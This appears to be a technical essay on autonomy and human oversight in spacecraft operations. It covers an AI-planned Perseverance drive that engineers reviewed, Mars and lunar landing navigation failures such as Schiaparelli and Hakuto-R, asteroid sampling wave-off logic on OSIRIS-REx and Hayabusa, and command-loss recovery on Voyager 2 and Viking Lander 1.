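According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then planned a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

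Engineers ran the usual simulation, reviewed the route themselves, and made a few changes before sending it to Mars. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" therefore applies to Claude's draft but not to the final version.

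Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve the time needed to plan a route. Two drives are too few to confirm that, and the saving will depend on how long people spend checking each plan.

Claude planned the drive, but the team decided whether to send the plan. A mistake in Claude's waypoints could reach the rover only if both the engineers and the simulation missed it, whereas no one reviews AutoNav's choice of path before the rover follows it. Human review was especially useful for the sand ripples, because AutoNav might not have recognised them as a hazard during the drive.

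## Landing on Mars without an override

When Perseverance stops between two craters to ask for its position, the delay costs it a day. During a landing, the same delay leaves operators no part in the outcome at all. Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021, when signals took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth, according to the event times in NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). Karlgaard, Schoenenberger and colleagues, in *Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing Instrumentation 2 Trajectory, Aerodynamics, and Atmosphere Reconstruction*, worked out the flight from its sensor data:

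| Time after entry | Event | Height above the landing site | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Capsule enters the atmosphere | 131 km | 5,334 m/s |
| 4:01 | Parachute opens | 12.6 km | 414 m/s |
| 4:23 | Heat shield drops away | 10.5 km | 146 m/s |
| 5:58 | Rover and its rocket stage drop out of the back shell and leave the parachute behind | 2.2 km | 82 m/s |
| 6:59 | Touchdown | 0 | 0.8 m/s |

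When controllers received the signal that the capsule had entered the atmosphere, the rover had already been on the ground for 4 minutes 23 seconds. A reply sent immediately would have reached Mars nearly 16 minutes after touchdown. Allen Chen, who led the landing team at JPL, told Spaceflight Now (2021) that he second-guessed himself all the way down "even though it's already happened".

### Why a lander cannot use safe mode

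A falling lander cannot wait for help the way a spacecraft in safe mode does. If Perseverance had stopped all activity 2.2 km up, with its parachute still attached, it would have hit the ground in about half a minute at well over 200 km/h.

It could not have gone back up either. A spacecraft sampling an asteroid can break off its approach and back away, which is called a wave-off, but a Mars lander does not carry nearly enough fuel to return to space. Every choice, including no choice, ends at the surface within minutes. Engineers therefore have to design a landing so that the software responds to a fault by continuing with whatever still works. (Teams switch off safe mode for a similar reason when a spacecraft brakes into orbit.)

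*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) describes the connection between Perseverance's landing camera system and the main landing software, which came from the Curiosity mission, as designed to "do no harm." If the camera system failed, the rover would still land, but without knowing which ground to avoid.

### Matching pictures to a map

During entry, a capsule estimates its position by adding up the accelerations and rotations it has measured since its last update. The errors add up too. Perseverance's engineers allowed for a position error of 3.2 km by the time the camera system started, which would make a map of hazards little use to the lander.

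Terrain-relative navigation corrects the error by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* and Johnson's slides describe the steps:

1. Before the landing, people turned orbital pictures into two maps of the area, a coarse one with 12-metre pixels and a fine one with 6-metre pixels.
2. From a height of at most 4.2 km, a camera photographed the ground. The software used the craft's height and tilt to redraw each picture as a view from straight above, at the same scale as the map.
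3. It took five patches from each of three pictures and searched the coarse map for the best match to each. The search area was 1,024 pixels across, or about 12 km, which left plenty of room for a 3.2 km error.
4. It then matched up to 150 smaller patches per picture against the fine map. With most of the error gone, it had to search only 100 pixels, or 600 metres.
5. It discarded matches that disagreed with the rest and combined the others with the measured accelerations and rotations.

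The engineers designed this to bring the error below 40 metres within ten seconds. Karlgaard and colleagues counted 42 position fixes during the real descent.

### Choosing where to land

A second program, Safe Target Selection, chose a landing point using the position and a map of hazards that people had marked in advance. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) lists these hazards as cliffs, rocks and dune fields from which a rover could not escape. The program calculated which targets the craft could reach with its fuel and picked the safest. It could move the landing point by up to 600 metres, according to NASA material reprinted by SciTechDaily.

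The rocket stage had to swerve anyway to avoid the parachute and back shell falling behind it, and the chosen target determined the direction.

Perseverance landed about 1.7 km southeast of the centre of the landing zone, in an area Chen called relatively rugged. SpaceNews quotes his description of the map, which showed safe ground in blue and hazards in red: "We found a parking lot." The rover stood on flat ground, tilted about 1.2 degrees.

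Mohan, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, compare the distance from the chosen target with what the team had expected:

| Measure | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Required | 60 m or less |
| Best estimate before landing | 33 m |
| Estimate from flight data afterwards | 8.53 m or less |
| Measured from pictures | 5 m |

The 5-metre landing error shows that the craft went where the software sent it, but not that the hazard map was right. The software used the descent pictures to find its position and did not search them for boulders. If people had missed a hazard in the orbital pictures, it would have stayed off the map, and the craft could have landed accurately on top of it.

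Terrain-relative navigation made landing on Mars safer, but the project used much of that added safety to land at a more interesting and more dangerous site. JPL explains that Jezero had originally seemed too hazardous to land in, and that the new system made landing there possible.

### The last two minutes of Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency lander built to practise for a later, larger mission, crashed on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, reports the findings of the inquiry he chaired as ESA's Inspector General.

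| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys, and about a second later its jolt saturates the rotation sensor |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away on a timer |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures the distance to the ground correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar after a consistency check has failed for more than five seconds |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its back shell and parachute |
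| 14:46:51 | The thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters shut down at a height of about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s, 37 seconds before its planned touchdown |

From the saturated sensor to the crash took just over two minutes, less time than a signal from Mars ever needs to reach Earth.

The rotation sensor could measure how fast the lander was turning only up to a maximum rate. Above that rate it raised a warning flag, and while the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second.

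The software calculated the lander's attitude, meaning which way it was pointing, by multiplying rate by time. The project believed that the flag stayed up for 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. Taking 150 degrees per second as an example, the difference is large:

150° per second × 0.015 seconds = 2.25°

150° per second × 1.1 seconds = 165°

The actual error in the lander's estimated orientation was about 165 degrees. The swinging soon died down and the lander hung almost straight below its parachute, but its software calculated that it was nearly upside down.

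This did no damage until the radar came on. Radar measures distance along the direction in which it points, so the software had to convert that distance to a height:

height = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so multiplying a distance of 3.7 km by the cosine of 165 degrees gives a height of −3.6 km. The lander was programmed to release its parachute below a certain height, and −3.6 km met that condition.

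The thrusters then shut down for the same reason. The software turned them off when the lander's energy, a combination of height and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, the energy is

g × h + v² / 2

where g is the gravity of Mars (3.7 m/s²), h is the height and v is the speed. At a height of −3.6 km, the total stays negative unless the lander is falling at more than about 160 m/s, which is faster than it was going when it crashed. The condition was therefore true at once, and the thrusters ran only for the three-second minimum. As the lander fell, it switched to surface mode and started up its instruments.

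### The check that would have broken the chain

The software did not reject heights below zero, which would have been the simplest check. It did compare the radar with its other sensors and found a mismatch. The designers had assumed that any mismatch would come from the radar, and had not planned for a correct radar reading combined with a wrong attitude estimate. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so the software used it after five seconds despite the mismatch.

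Using the radar was right, because waiting would also have ended in a crash. The mistake was combining its readings with the attitude estimate. Tolker-Nielsen points out that the radar echoes proved the lander was facing the ground, since an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky.

Detecting a negative height would not have been enough, because the lander also needed another way to calculate its height. The inquiry board believed that the lander could have used the radar to work out its angle from the vertical, and that this might have saved the landing. Even a crude assumption that the lander hung straight down would have helped. It was swinging by less than 3 degrees, so the error in height at 3.7 km would have been about 5 metres.

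### Why testing did not find the fault

Nobody can rehearse a Mars landing from start to finish on Earth, so the project relied on simulation. Engineers ran many simulated descents with randomly varied conditions, a technique called Monte Carlo analysis. The results of this technique, which NASA also uses, depend on the models inside the simulation.

The parachute model underestimated the motion. It left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed, and the board found that this pulsing alone could explain the fast rotation. After the crash, NASA and JPL simulated the same deployment with a more detailed model, and in many runs the rotation rate exceeded the sensor's maximum.

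The project also had a test bench with real electronics, but it could not subject the rotation sensor to realistic motion, so engineers used the sensor only to check wiring and polarity. For everything else they used a mathematical model written by the main contractor rather than the sensor's manufacturer. The bench also used the same gentle parachute model, so no test combined a violent parachute opening with the sensor's real behaviour. A drop test of the parachute had been cancelled, but it would have taken place below the speed of sound and would not have revealed the problem.

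The one warning came from the project's own simulations, which showed that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible. Engineers did not then study the worst case. They expected rates to stay below the sensor's maximum, so they did not plan for saturation.

Tolker-Nielsen calls the long-lasting flag the fundamental cause. Nobody measured how long the flag lasted when the sensor was delivered, though a single bench test could have shown it. If it had lasted 15 milliseconds, he writes, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably have gone unnoticed. A successful landing would therefore have been poor evidence that the software was sound.

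### Hakuto-R and the altitude reading it rejected

A plausibility check caused Hakuto-R, a Moon lander from the Japanese company ispace, to crash on 25 April 2023, so adding more of these checks may not be enough to prevent failures like Schiaparelli's.

As Hakuto-R flew over the rim of the Atlas crater towards its landing site inside, the ground dropped away by about 3 km. The laser rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in height. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the software filtered out abrupt changes to protect the lander from faulty hardware. It therefore treated the correct reading as a fault. According to ispace's account in Digital Trends, the software ignored the rangefinder from then on.

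SpaceNews reports that the lander continued to use its own altitude estimate, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell freely.

Tolker-Nielsen's recommendations for later landers include a check on how fast the calculated height changes. Hakuto-R shows that such a check has to account for the terrain. A height below ground is always impossible, but a jump of 3 km is only unusual and can be real where the ground drops sharply. Hakuto-R's filter also appears to have had no way to readmit the sensor, even though its readings kept agreeing with the crater floor, which a broken rangefinder's would be very unlikely to do.

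The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a signal takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back, which is short enough to send a command during a landing. But to save Hakuto-R, an operator would have had to notice that the lander's height estimate was wrong, work out that the rejected sensor was correct, and have a tested command ready to restore it, all before the fuel ran out. Even with all the flight data, the company took a month to publish its explanation. Once the fuel was gone, no command could have helped, even though a fall from 5 km takes more than a minute in the Moon's gravity.

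### Landings in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has attempted a Mars landing since 2021, so the newer evidence comes from the Moon. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright in March 2025 and operated for a full lunar day. According to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026), every earlier private lander had crashed or tipped over.

Two other private landers failed that year, and both had trouble measuring their height. Intuitive Machines' Athena ended up on its side in March, and ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June after its rangefinder was slow to return valid readings. The correct measurements arrived too late for a better filter to have saved Resilience.

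*Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that by late October none of the four American robotic landers planned for 2026 had launched, and China had postponed Chang'e-7. Blue Ghost shows that a private company can land a spacecraft well, but one success among several failures does not change the overall pattern.

### Oversight before the landing

People can oversee a landing only by preparing for it. They decide which ground is safe, set the conditions in which the software must work, and use simulation to look for cases it cannot handle.

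Perseverance's engineers wrote down those conditions in detail. Johnson's list for the camera system includes a vertical speed of 60 to 115 m/s, a tilt of less than 45 degrees, the Sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, and terrain that varies in height by less than 150 metres. Reviewers can also use a list like this to check whether the conditions still hold when plans change.

ispace (2023) names the decision to move Hakuto-R's landing site, made after the critical design review of February 2021, as a major contributing factor in the failed landing. Although the software had not changed, its approval no longer applied to the new route. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately cover the terrain on that route.

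Schiaparelli's project also gave up the lander's backup electronics partway through because it was short of money. Mars launch opportunities come only every 26 months, and Tolker-Nielsen writes that the schedule pressure made shortcuts more likely in how the lander detected and handled faults.

Engineers can prepare well for a landing without predicting conditions perfectly. Karlgaard and colleagues found that the air high above Jezero was up to 150 percent denser than expected, which caused the capsule to begin steering early. It still landed 5 metres from its target because the software measured the conditions and corrected for them. Schiaparelli's parachute also behaved differently from the model, but its software depended on the model being right.

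During a descent, people can still collect data for the next one. Schiaparelli sent 8 kilobits per second to an orbiter on the way down, enough for the board to reconstruct the failure almost second by second. The lander stored other readings to send after landing, so the board recommended choosing more carefully which readings later landers transmit during each phase of the descent.

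## Collecting samples from asteroids

A spacecraft descending to a small asteroid can back away and try again another day, unlike a lander falling towards Mars, because the asteroid's gravity is so weak that a short burn carries the craft away. NASA's OSIRIS-REx had this option when it collected a sample from Bennu, a rubble pile about 500 metres wide, on 20 October 2020. Bennu was then about 334 million km from Earth, so a signal took 18.5 minutes to arrive.

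OSIRIS-REx collected its sample without landing. It touched the ground with a sampling head on the end of an arm, blew loose material into the head with a burst of nitrogen, and backed away. The spacecraft made its last safety check 5 metres up, about 50 seconds before contact at its descent speed of 10 centimetres per second, so nobody on Earth could take part in the decision.

### Why the team stopped relying on lasers

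Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues explain in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* that the spacecraft was originally required to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. A simple guidance method based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, met this requirement with more than 20 percent to spare. But when the spacecraft arrived at Bennu in December 2018, its pictures showed many more boulders than expected. The largest hazard-free patches had a radius of at most 8 metres, giving them about a tenth of the area the designers had counted on.

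Lidar measures the distance to the ground, but it does not directly show how far the spacecraft has drifted sideways. Engineers also worried that Bennu's patchy brightness would upset the circuit that adjusts the lidar's sensitivity. They had a backup called Natural Feature Tracking (NFT), which navigates using pictures of the ground. According to GPS World's *Optical navigation enables sample collection from asteroid*, the mission added NFT at the critical design review, years before anyone had seen Bennu up close.

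### How Natural Feature Tracking works

*Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* describes a method that resembles the terrain-relative navigation Perseverance used, except that NFT works from three-dimensional models of individual features:

1. Before the descent, people build terrain models from earlier pictures and load a catalogue of surface features onto the spacecraft.
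2. The software predicts where the spacecraft is and draws each feature as it should look from there.
3. The camera takes a picture, and the software searches it for the best match to each predicted view.
4. The software corrects its estimate of position and velocity using the difference between where a feature appears and where it should have appeared.
5. It uses the new estimate to adjust the coming burns.

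The fourth step uses a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain, the prediction or the picture. For a single measurement of position, the formula is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the uncertainty) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement from the picture. If the prediction is ten times as uncertain as the measurement, P is 100 times R and K is 0.99, so the software corrects for almost the whole difference between the two.

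The brightness variations that worried the lidar engineers helped NFT. *Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022) found that they contributed a great deal to good matches, and that the shape of the ground alone was not enough.

On the way to Nightingale, the site the team chose, the spacecraft used NFT at Checkpoint, 125 metres above the ground and about four hours after leaving orbit. The engineers had planned the path so that the spacecraft would miss Bennu if the next burn failed. They expected the position error along the path to be as large as 50 metres by Checkpoint, and expected NFT to reduce the uncertainty to about 2 metres. Both are three-sigma figures, which errors should rarely exceed. The software then updated two burns, one at Checkpoint and one ten minutes later, 50 metres above the ground. The second burn matched the spacecraft's sideways speed to the turning surface,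 and after that the spacecraft fell freely.

### The decision at 5 metres

The team gave the spacecraft authority to abort a sampling attempt. In the original design, it would abort only if it was heading too far from the centre of the site. This protected against a gross navigation error but ignored individual boulders, so the engineers had the spacecraft also check where it was heading against a hazard map.

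People prepared the map. *OSIRIS-REx* (2017) describes a plan to survey the whole asteroid, mark objects larger than 21 centimetres and class the terrain as safe or unsafe. For the wave-off map, Berry's team also considered that the spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees during contact, which made even flat ground dangerous if a large boulder stood beside it.

During the final fall, NFT predicted the point of contact, with an expected uncertainty of less than 1.27 metres. The software then added up the probability of touching each unsafe part of the map:

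P(unsafe) = ∫ p(x, y) dx dy, taken over the hazards

Here p(x, y) is the probability density of contact at each point. If the total exceeded a threshold the team had set, the spacecraft would fire its engines early and leave. NASA's *Natural Feature Tracking* shows the result as a map coloured green where the spacecraft may continue and red or yellow where it must back away. Yellow areas are free of hazards but too close to red ones.

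In their analysis, Berry and colleagues set the threshold so that the total chance of unsafe contact at a site was 0.5 percent, half of what the mission's requirement allowed. The chance of success on one attempt is

P(success) = 1 − P(wave-off) − P(unsafe)

A stricter threshold lowers the risk of unsafe contact but makes a wave-off more likely. The new rule also let the team consider a site smaller than the area where the spacecraft might touch down, because a bad approach would usually end in a wave-off rather than a collision.

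A rough calculation shows how much the wave-off probability depended on better navigation. Suppose that the safe ground is a circle of radius R and that errors spread equally in all directions with standard deviation σ. The chance of heading outside the circle is

P = exp(−R² / 2σ²)

Before launch, simulations gave a three-sigma error of up to 20 metres, or a σ of 6.7 metres. With R = 8 metres, the spacecraft would head outside the circle 49 percent of the time. The team then used flight data to improve its models of the thrusters and of small forces such as sunlight, which helped cut the three-sigma error at Nightingale to 8.1 metres. With the smaller error, the chance of heading outside the circle falls to 1.3 percent. The real figure would have been higher, because the safe ground was irregular and the software also had to avoid areas close to hazards.

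The team preferred Nightingale to Osprey, the backup site, even though Osprey offered a better chance of touching the surface. Nightingale had more fine-grained material and a relatively high chance of yielding the required 60 grams. The choice was reasonable because a poor approach would probably just mean trying again.

### Rehearsals with planned wave-offs

The team handed over the descent to the spacecraft in stages. *Alternative Sample Mass Measurement Technique for OSIRIS-REX Sample Collection Phase* (2021) describes dress rehearsals in which the spacecraft flew the sampling sequence but backed away at a planned stage. In April 2020 it went as far as the Checkpoint burn, and in August it continued through the burn that matched Bennu's rotation. Each rehearsal let engineers practise the retreat and compare the spacecraft's behaviour with their predictions before allowing it closer.

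In October the spacecraft had permission to continue to the surface. It touched down within 1 metre of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt, according to *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022). That accuracy is strong evidence that the navigation worked. The evidence for the hazard check is weaker because the check never triggered a wave-off, and the rehearsals had tested only retreats that people had scheduled.

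### Hayabusa's unnoticed landing

Fifteen years earlier, Japan's Hayabusa tried but failed to abort a descent to the asteroid Itokawa. Signals took 16 minutes to reach it, according to Astronomy's *Hayabusa owns a piece of the rock*.

Controllers could still intervene while the spacecraft was high up. In JAXA's *Hayabusa's Practice Descent (Rehearsal) on November 4th*, the Japanese space agency recounts how the navigation computer detected anomalous data at about 700 metres, and the ground sent a command to abort. The first sampling attempt, later that month, went much lower. JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) gives the sequence for 20 November:

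| Japan time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | 40 m | Hayabusa slows from 12 to 3 cm/s and leaves a target marker to fall ahead of it |
| 05:40 | 17 m | After hovering at 25 m, it begins to fall freely, lines itself up with the ground and replaces telemetry with a simple beacon signal |
| Soon afterwards | Below 17 m | A sensor reports an obstacle, and the software tries to abort but continues the descent |
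| About 06:10 | Surface | Hayabusa touches down at about 10 cm/s and bounces |
| About 06:30 | Surface | It bounces again, then settles |
| 06:58 | Surface | It takes off on an emergency command from Earth |

The abort failed because two safety rules conflicted. One required Hayabusa to climb away from an obstacle. The other let it fire its engines to leave only if its tilt was within a set margin, presumably because thrust in the wrong direction could have pushed it into the ground. Its tilt was outside the margin, so the software continued the descent as the safer option.

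The attempted abort also kept the touchdown sensor from activating, so when Hayabusa landed after all, it did not fire the projectile meant to knock material into its sampler. It stayed on the surface for about half an hour. Its thrusters kept firing for 15 milliseconds every second to correct its attitude, but the thrust was too weak to lift it.

Controllers knew none of this because the spacecraft had stopped sending telemetry, as planned, and it landed while tracking was passing from NASA's antennas to a Japanese station. Nobody was measuring the Doppler shift in the signal, which would have revealed the landing. Clark (2005), in *Asteroid probe fails to land for sampling mission*, reported that officials had confirmed the craft had not touched down as planned.

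After take-off, Hayabusa went into safe mode and took two days to recover, which delayed the download of its recorded data. By 23 November, Lakdawalla could report in *Big News for Hayabusa* (2005) that the spacecraft had landed. *Touchdown of the Hayabusa Spacecraft at the Muses Sea on Itokawa* (Yano, Kubota and colleagues, 2006), the mission team's paper in *Science*, counts this landing as the first of two touchdowns.

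OSIRIS-REx had a more dependable way to leave the surface than Hayabusa did. Its engineers chose a back-away burn of 70 centimetres per second, enough to escape Bennu even after the worst contact they had considered. Hayabusa's abort rule worked only within a range of tilts, and the spacecraft was outside that range when it needed to leave.

### What a false wave-off costs

Hayabusa's obstacle sensors had also been too sensitive in rehearsals and contributed to aborted descents. JAXA reported at the time that the team left only three safeguards active for the second sampling attempt, on 26 November. The spacecraft would abort if its lidar could no longer detect Itokawa, if two of the four beams of its laser range finder failed, or if it tilted more than 60 degrees from the terrain. This time it touched the surface briefly, as planned.

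Removing safeguards before a risky descent sounds reckless, but a false alarm has a price too. Let p be the probability of a harmful contact, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of a wave-off. Backing away makes sense when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If waving off a descent is 1 percent as bad as losing the spacecraft, the software should back away whenever the risk of loss exceeds 1 percent. A Mars lander that breaks off its descent is lost anyway, so no risk is high enough to justify doing so.

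OSIRIS-REx could use a cautious wave-off rule. It could make up to three sampling attempts, and a wave-off before contact would have used fuel but none of the nitrogen. The mission had a backup date in January 2021, so a false alarm would have delayed sampling by about three months.

Repeated attempts help most when false alarms are independent of each other. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. But a sensor that is too sensitive may stop every approach for the same reason. Hayabusa's team had to change the rule because another attempt with the same sensor settings might also have been aborted. Each attempt also required tracking time on NASA's antennas, which JAXA could not be sure of getting.

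### Tianwen-2 at Kamoʻoalewa

China's first asteroid sampling mission, Tianwen-2, photographed its target, Kamoʻoalewa, from about 20 km on 2 July 2026. Xinhua's *China's Tianwen-2 probe reaches target asteroid, starts scientific exploration* (2026) reports that pictures taken during the approach reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's position from hundreds of kilometres to a few. Kamoʻoalewa turns once in about 28 minutes and has a mean diameter of about 27 metres, although HuffPost Greece gives its width as about 40 metres.

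Cameron (2026), in *Chinese spacecraft beams back first image of Earth's “mini moon”*, puts Kamoʻoalewa between 9 and 25 million miles (14 and 40 million km) from Earth, so a signal takes 48 seconds to just over two minutes to travel one way. The delay is much shorter than at Bennu, but the asteroid would still turn 20 to 60 degrees in the time it takes a picture to reach controllers and their reply to reach the spacecraft.

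The rotation also makes it hard to stay on the surface. At the equator, the ratio of the outward acceleration to the asteroid's gravity is

3ω² / (4πGρ)

where ω is the rotation rate, G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density. For a roughly spherical asteroid with a density of 2,500 kg per cubic metre, the ratio is about 20. It does not depend on the width, so the disagreement over size does not matter here. A spacecraft that touched down near the equator would drift off unless it held on.

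Tianwen-2 can collect samples by briefly touching the surface, hovering over it, or attaching itself to it. Astronomy's *Tianwen-2 arrives at target asteroid Kamoʻoalewa* says four robotic arms with drills would clamp onto the rock in the third method. No spacecraft has tried this at an asteroid. It would also complicate an abort, since the craft would have to release its grip before backing away.

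The mission's stated strategy is "flying, exploring and deciding at the same time". Xinhua reports that Tianwen-2 will use the safest and most effective sampling method based on the survey findings, with guidance from the ground team. HuffPost Greece relays an early assessment that Kamoʻoalewa is probably a loose pile of material with few flat places to touch down. The Chinese space agency says this greatly increases the risk of sampling.

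*China's Tianwen-2 mission has (probably) arrived at a quasi-moon of Earth* (Stahl, 2026) gives the planned departure date as 24 April 2027, 296 days after the picture from 20 km. OSIRIS-REx sampled Bennu 687 days after arriving there. China had announced no sampling attempt by early November 2026, and a longer survey leaves less time to retry an aborted approach.

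## Spacecraft that lose contact with Earth

A spacecraft that backs away from an asteroid can wait for its team to plan another attempt, as long as it can still receive commands. If its receiver fails or its antenna turns away from Earth, the team may be unable to send a correction. The spacecraft then has to restore the link itself, usually starting when its command-loss timer runs out.

### What happens when the timer runs out

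The timer counts down continuously and resets to its starting value, usually several days according to Morgan, whenever the spacecraft receives a command. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault in the spacecraft. Without trying to diagnose the fault, it changes the spacecraft's configuration step by step, pausing after each change so that the team can try to get a command through.

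On Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, the steps were:

1. Enter safe mode, point the high-gain antenna at the Sun and set the radio to a known state, then wait 15 hours. (Seen from Saturn, Earth is always within about 6 degrees of the Sun, so a low-gain antenna facing the same way covers it with its wide beam.)
2. Replace some of the radio equipment with its spares, then wait five to seven hours.
3. Continue through the other radio units, antennas and orientations, with a similar wait after each group of changes.
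4. Switch to the other main computer and start again.

As soon as a command arrives, the process stops, the timer resets, and the spacecraft stays in the configuration that worked.

The pauses are long partly because signals take time to travel. If a signal takes 80 minutes each way, news of a change and the team's reply spend 2 hours 40 minutes in transit. A five-hour pause leaves the team 2 hours 20 minutes to find the signal and send a command. A team that already suspects a problem can save time by sending commands without waiting for an answer.

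JPL's other fault responses switch off after their last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response repeats until a command arrives, because if it stopped before contact was restored, no one could help the spacecraft.

The command-loss timer also protects against some operator mistakes, because it responds to the absence of commands, whatever the reason. If a command sequence switches off the receiver by mistake, the timer runs down just as it would if the receiver had broken.

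### How long the timer should run

A short timer causes false alarms. The software cannot distinguish a broken receiver from a team that has sent nothing, so operators have to send a command before each countdown ends, even if the spacecraft needs none. If they miss a deadline, a healthy spacecraft stops its observations, enters safe mode and eventually starts switching from working radio units to backups. A long timer avoids this, but a spacecraft with a real fault then waits longer for help, perhaps while its batteries drain.

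The setting T therefore has to satisfy

G < T < S − R

where G is the longest expected gap between commands, S is how long the craft can survive without help, and R is the time it needs to try all its configurations. Suppose a craft can survive for 30 days and needs five days for the full set of responses. If the longest gap is a week, any setting between 7 and 25 days will do. A 20-day solar conjunction narrows the choice to between 20 and 25 days.

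Gaps between contacts can also be longer than planned. Viking Lander 1, which had been on Mars since 1976, had low priority for antenna time in its last years. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, lists four consecutive contacts that the project gave up to Voyager in the summer of 1981, leaving 38 days between successful contacts. A 30-day timer would have expired even though the lander was working normally.

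### Voyager 2 in July and August 2023

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands mistakenly turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft, launched in 1977 to explore the outer planets, was 19.9 billion km away, so the centre of the antenna's beam missed Earth by about 695 million km, more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Voyager 2 could no longer receive ordinary commands or send back data.

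Voyager 2 was already programmed to reorient itself in mid-October, which would point its antenna at Earth again. Unlike a command-loss response, this reorientation would have happened even if nothing had gone wrong, so it did not depend on a timer or on detecting a fault. The team could have waited about 12 weeks for it without intervening.

JPL reported that antennas on Earth had picked up Voyager's carrier signal. It was too faint to carry readable data, but it confirmed that the spacecraft was still operating. The team decided to try sending a much stronger signal, which it called a "shout", while the spacecraft's antenna was still pointing the wrong way.

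The size of the beam helps to explain why a shout could work when the data could not get through. For a dish antenna, the width of the beam in degrees is roughly

70 × λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the dish. Voyager's dish is 3.7 metres across. It receives commands at a wavelength of about 14 cm and sends data at about 3.6 cm, so the receiving beam is about 2.7 degrees wide and the transmitting beam only 0.7 degrees. With the antenna 2 degrees off, Earth was a little outside the receiving beam but far outside the transmitting one. Engineers could use more power on Earth to make up for the weaker reception, but they could not give Voyager a stronger transmitter.

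NASA used its highest-power transmitter, according to Ahmed (2023), and sent the command from its station in Canberra, Australia. JPL had warned that the attempt might fail. Signals took 18.5 hours to travel each way, so controllers had to wait 37 hours to find out whether it had worked. NASA says data began to arrive at 12:29 a.m. Eastern time on 4 August, which implies that the command was sent at about 11:30 a.m. on 2 August.

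The shout restored contact after two weeks, about ten weeks before Voyager's automatic reorientation in October would have. That reorientation made the situation much less dangerous, since the team could try something uncertain and still expect Voyager to turn back toward Earth if the attempt failed.

### Viking Lander 1 in November 1982

Viking Lander 1 permanently lost contact with Earth after a faulty command sequence. One of its two command receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the high-gain antenna. A stored program kept that antenna pointed at Earth, using data that would remain valid until 1994. The lander needed this program both to receive commands and to transmit.

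The lander's batteries were also wearing out. On 19 November 1982, an antenna in Australia sent a new charging sequence meant to make them last longer, but the lander did not transmit when expected. The project team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. About a week later, they discovered that the charging sequence had overwritten the pointing data for the lander's antenna. The lander was using battery settings to aim the antenna, so it would face Earth only by chance.

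The routine checks on Earth could not catch this kind of mistake. Before a transmission, staff checked that the station had the right bit pattern for each command, which would reveal a typing error but not a correctly typed command for the wrong memory location.

The team tried strong signals here too, but the lander never answered. The team had calculated that an 80-kilowatt transmission would give the lander 10 to 25 times the power it needed, even well away from the centre of the antenna's beam. Engineers thought the antenna might not be pointing where their simulation placed it, and the computer might also have lost power. They could therefore trace the loss of contact to the overwritten data, but they could not establish why every attempt to restore it failed.

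The recovery team also sent several invalid transmissions in early December because it had left out a required 256-bit sequence. Staff entered long lists of commands by hand, at two minutes per command, until new software automated the work in February 1983. They then sent 312 commands in one session.

In January 1982, the Viking team uploaded a program to Viking Lander 1 in case its last receiver failed. The program would make the lander transmit automatically if no command got through for eight planned contacts, or 56 to 64 days. On 3 February 1983, the team listened for one of these transmissions and heard nothing. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced a plan to listen again on 5 May, but the lander stayed silent.

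The automatic transmission used the high-gain antenna and the pointing data that the command had overwritten, so the signal could have missed Earth even if the lander was transmitting on schedule. Voyager's default was more useful because it corrected the direction of the antenna, which was what the command had changed. Viking might have had a better chance if its software could have restored the pointing data from a protected copy after a long silence.

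### MAVEN after December 2025

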